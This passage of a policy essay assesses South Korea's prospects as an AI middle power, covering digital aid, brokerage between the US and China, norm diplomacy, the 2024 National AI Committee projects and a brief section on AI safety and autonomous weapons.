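In an independent assessment, *South Korea as a Fourth Industrial Revolution Middle Power?*, Dongwoo Kim (2021) argued that a middle power needs technology, networks and a convincing way of governing new technologies, and judged that Korea had all three. Korea came first in Bloomberg's 2021 innovation index and second in the United Nations' 2020 survey of digital government. These rankings show that Korea was good at using digital technology in general, but they are weak evidence about whether it could build leading AI models.

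Dongwoo Kim's evidence on networks is more useful for testing Kim Sang-bae's coalition diplomacy. Digital projects made up 15 per cent of Korea's foreign aid, compared with 3 per cent of Japan's and 2 per cent of America's. Korea had exported a digital system to Indonesia's tax agency and helped build a data centre for national identity cards in Tanzania. It therefore already has working relationships with governments that may want help with AI.

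Brokerage looks less promising. Dongwoo Kim points out that a middle power has room to act only while governments treat most digital technology as a non-security matter. American officials welcomed help from smaller countries but expected it to help check China, which bought more than a quarter of Korea's exports. A broker needs both sides to tolerate its dealings with the other, and Kim Sang-bae's work since 2021 describes both sides as becoming less willing to do so. If his diagnosis is right, brokerage is the hardest of his three diplomatic tasks as well as the first.

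Norm diplomacy depends on Korea's record at home. Dongwoo Kim thought developing countries might trust a democracy that had grown rich within living memory, but he worried that Korean governments still put growth ahead of social and ethical concerns. Korea's COVID-19 contact tracing used personal data in very intrusive ways, at least by Western standards, and a start-up's chatbot, Lee Luda, caused an ethical scandal. A country with too many such cases would have trouble persuading others to adopt its rules.

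The government's plans mostly aimed to strengthen AI at home. In September 2024 the National AI Committee announced four flagship projects, which Kim listed in his December lecture. The government would increase fifteenfold the supply of advanced graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, partly through a national computing centre. It would support Korean AI chips and encourage private companies to invest 65 trillion won between 2024 and 2027. By 2030, 70 per cent of industry and 95 per cent of the public sector were to be using AI. The committee also wanted Korea to develop expertise in AI safety and security early and to lead in global AI governance.

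Much of this matches Kim's call for self-strengthening, but that is not evidence he influenced it. The committee announced the projects almost ten weeks before his lecture, and other Koreans had been asking for domestic technology for years. Kim treated the plan as a beginning and told his audience that Korea had to go beyond it. The projects also date from the presidency of Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office in April 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the government is doing in 2026.

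SPRI's old complaint about smart farms also applies to the 2030 targets. A factory can buy an AI scheduling program, count as a user and still plan its shifts in a spreadsheet. If Koreans make little use of AI because they lack skills or don't trust it, more processors will help only a little. Surveys of what workers do differently after their employer adopts AI would test the policy better than the adoption rate does.

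### AI safety

Kim's most specific warning about AI safety concerns weapons. In his January 2023 talk, he said that an enemy could hack an autonomous weapon and turn it on the side that deployed it. He also recognised that such weapons could fail on their own, because larger and more complicated software has more room for faults, and said that countries needed to prepare for accidents. He thought automated cyber attacks and AI defences might one day fight each other with no people involved.

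In the 2024 slides, Kim treats AI safety mostly as a matter for diplomats. He notes that China, the United States and the European Union mean different things by AI security, from the safety of society to the stability of a regime, and that the norms they propose reflect their interests. He wanted middle powers to look beyond security towards a vision of "AI peace". Neither the talk nor the slides explain how a developer should test a civilian AI model or what should happen if it fails. If the Korean government wanted to lead on AI safety, it would need engineers to answer those questions before its diplomats had much to offer.
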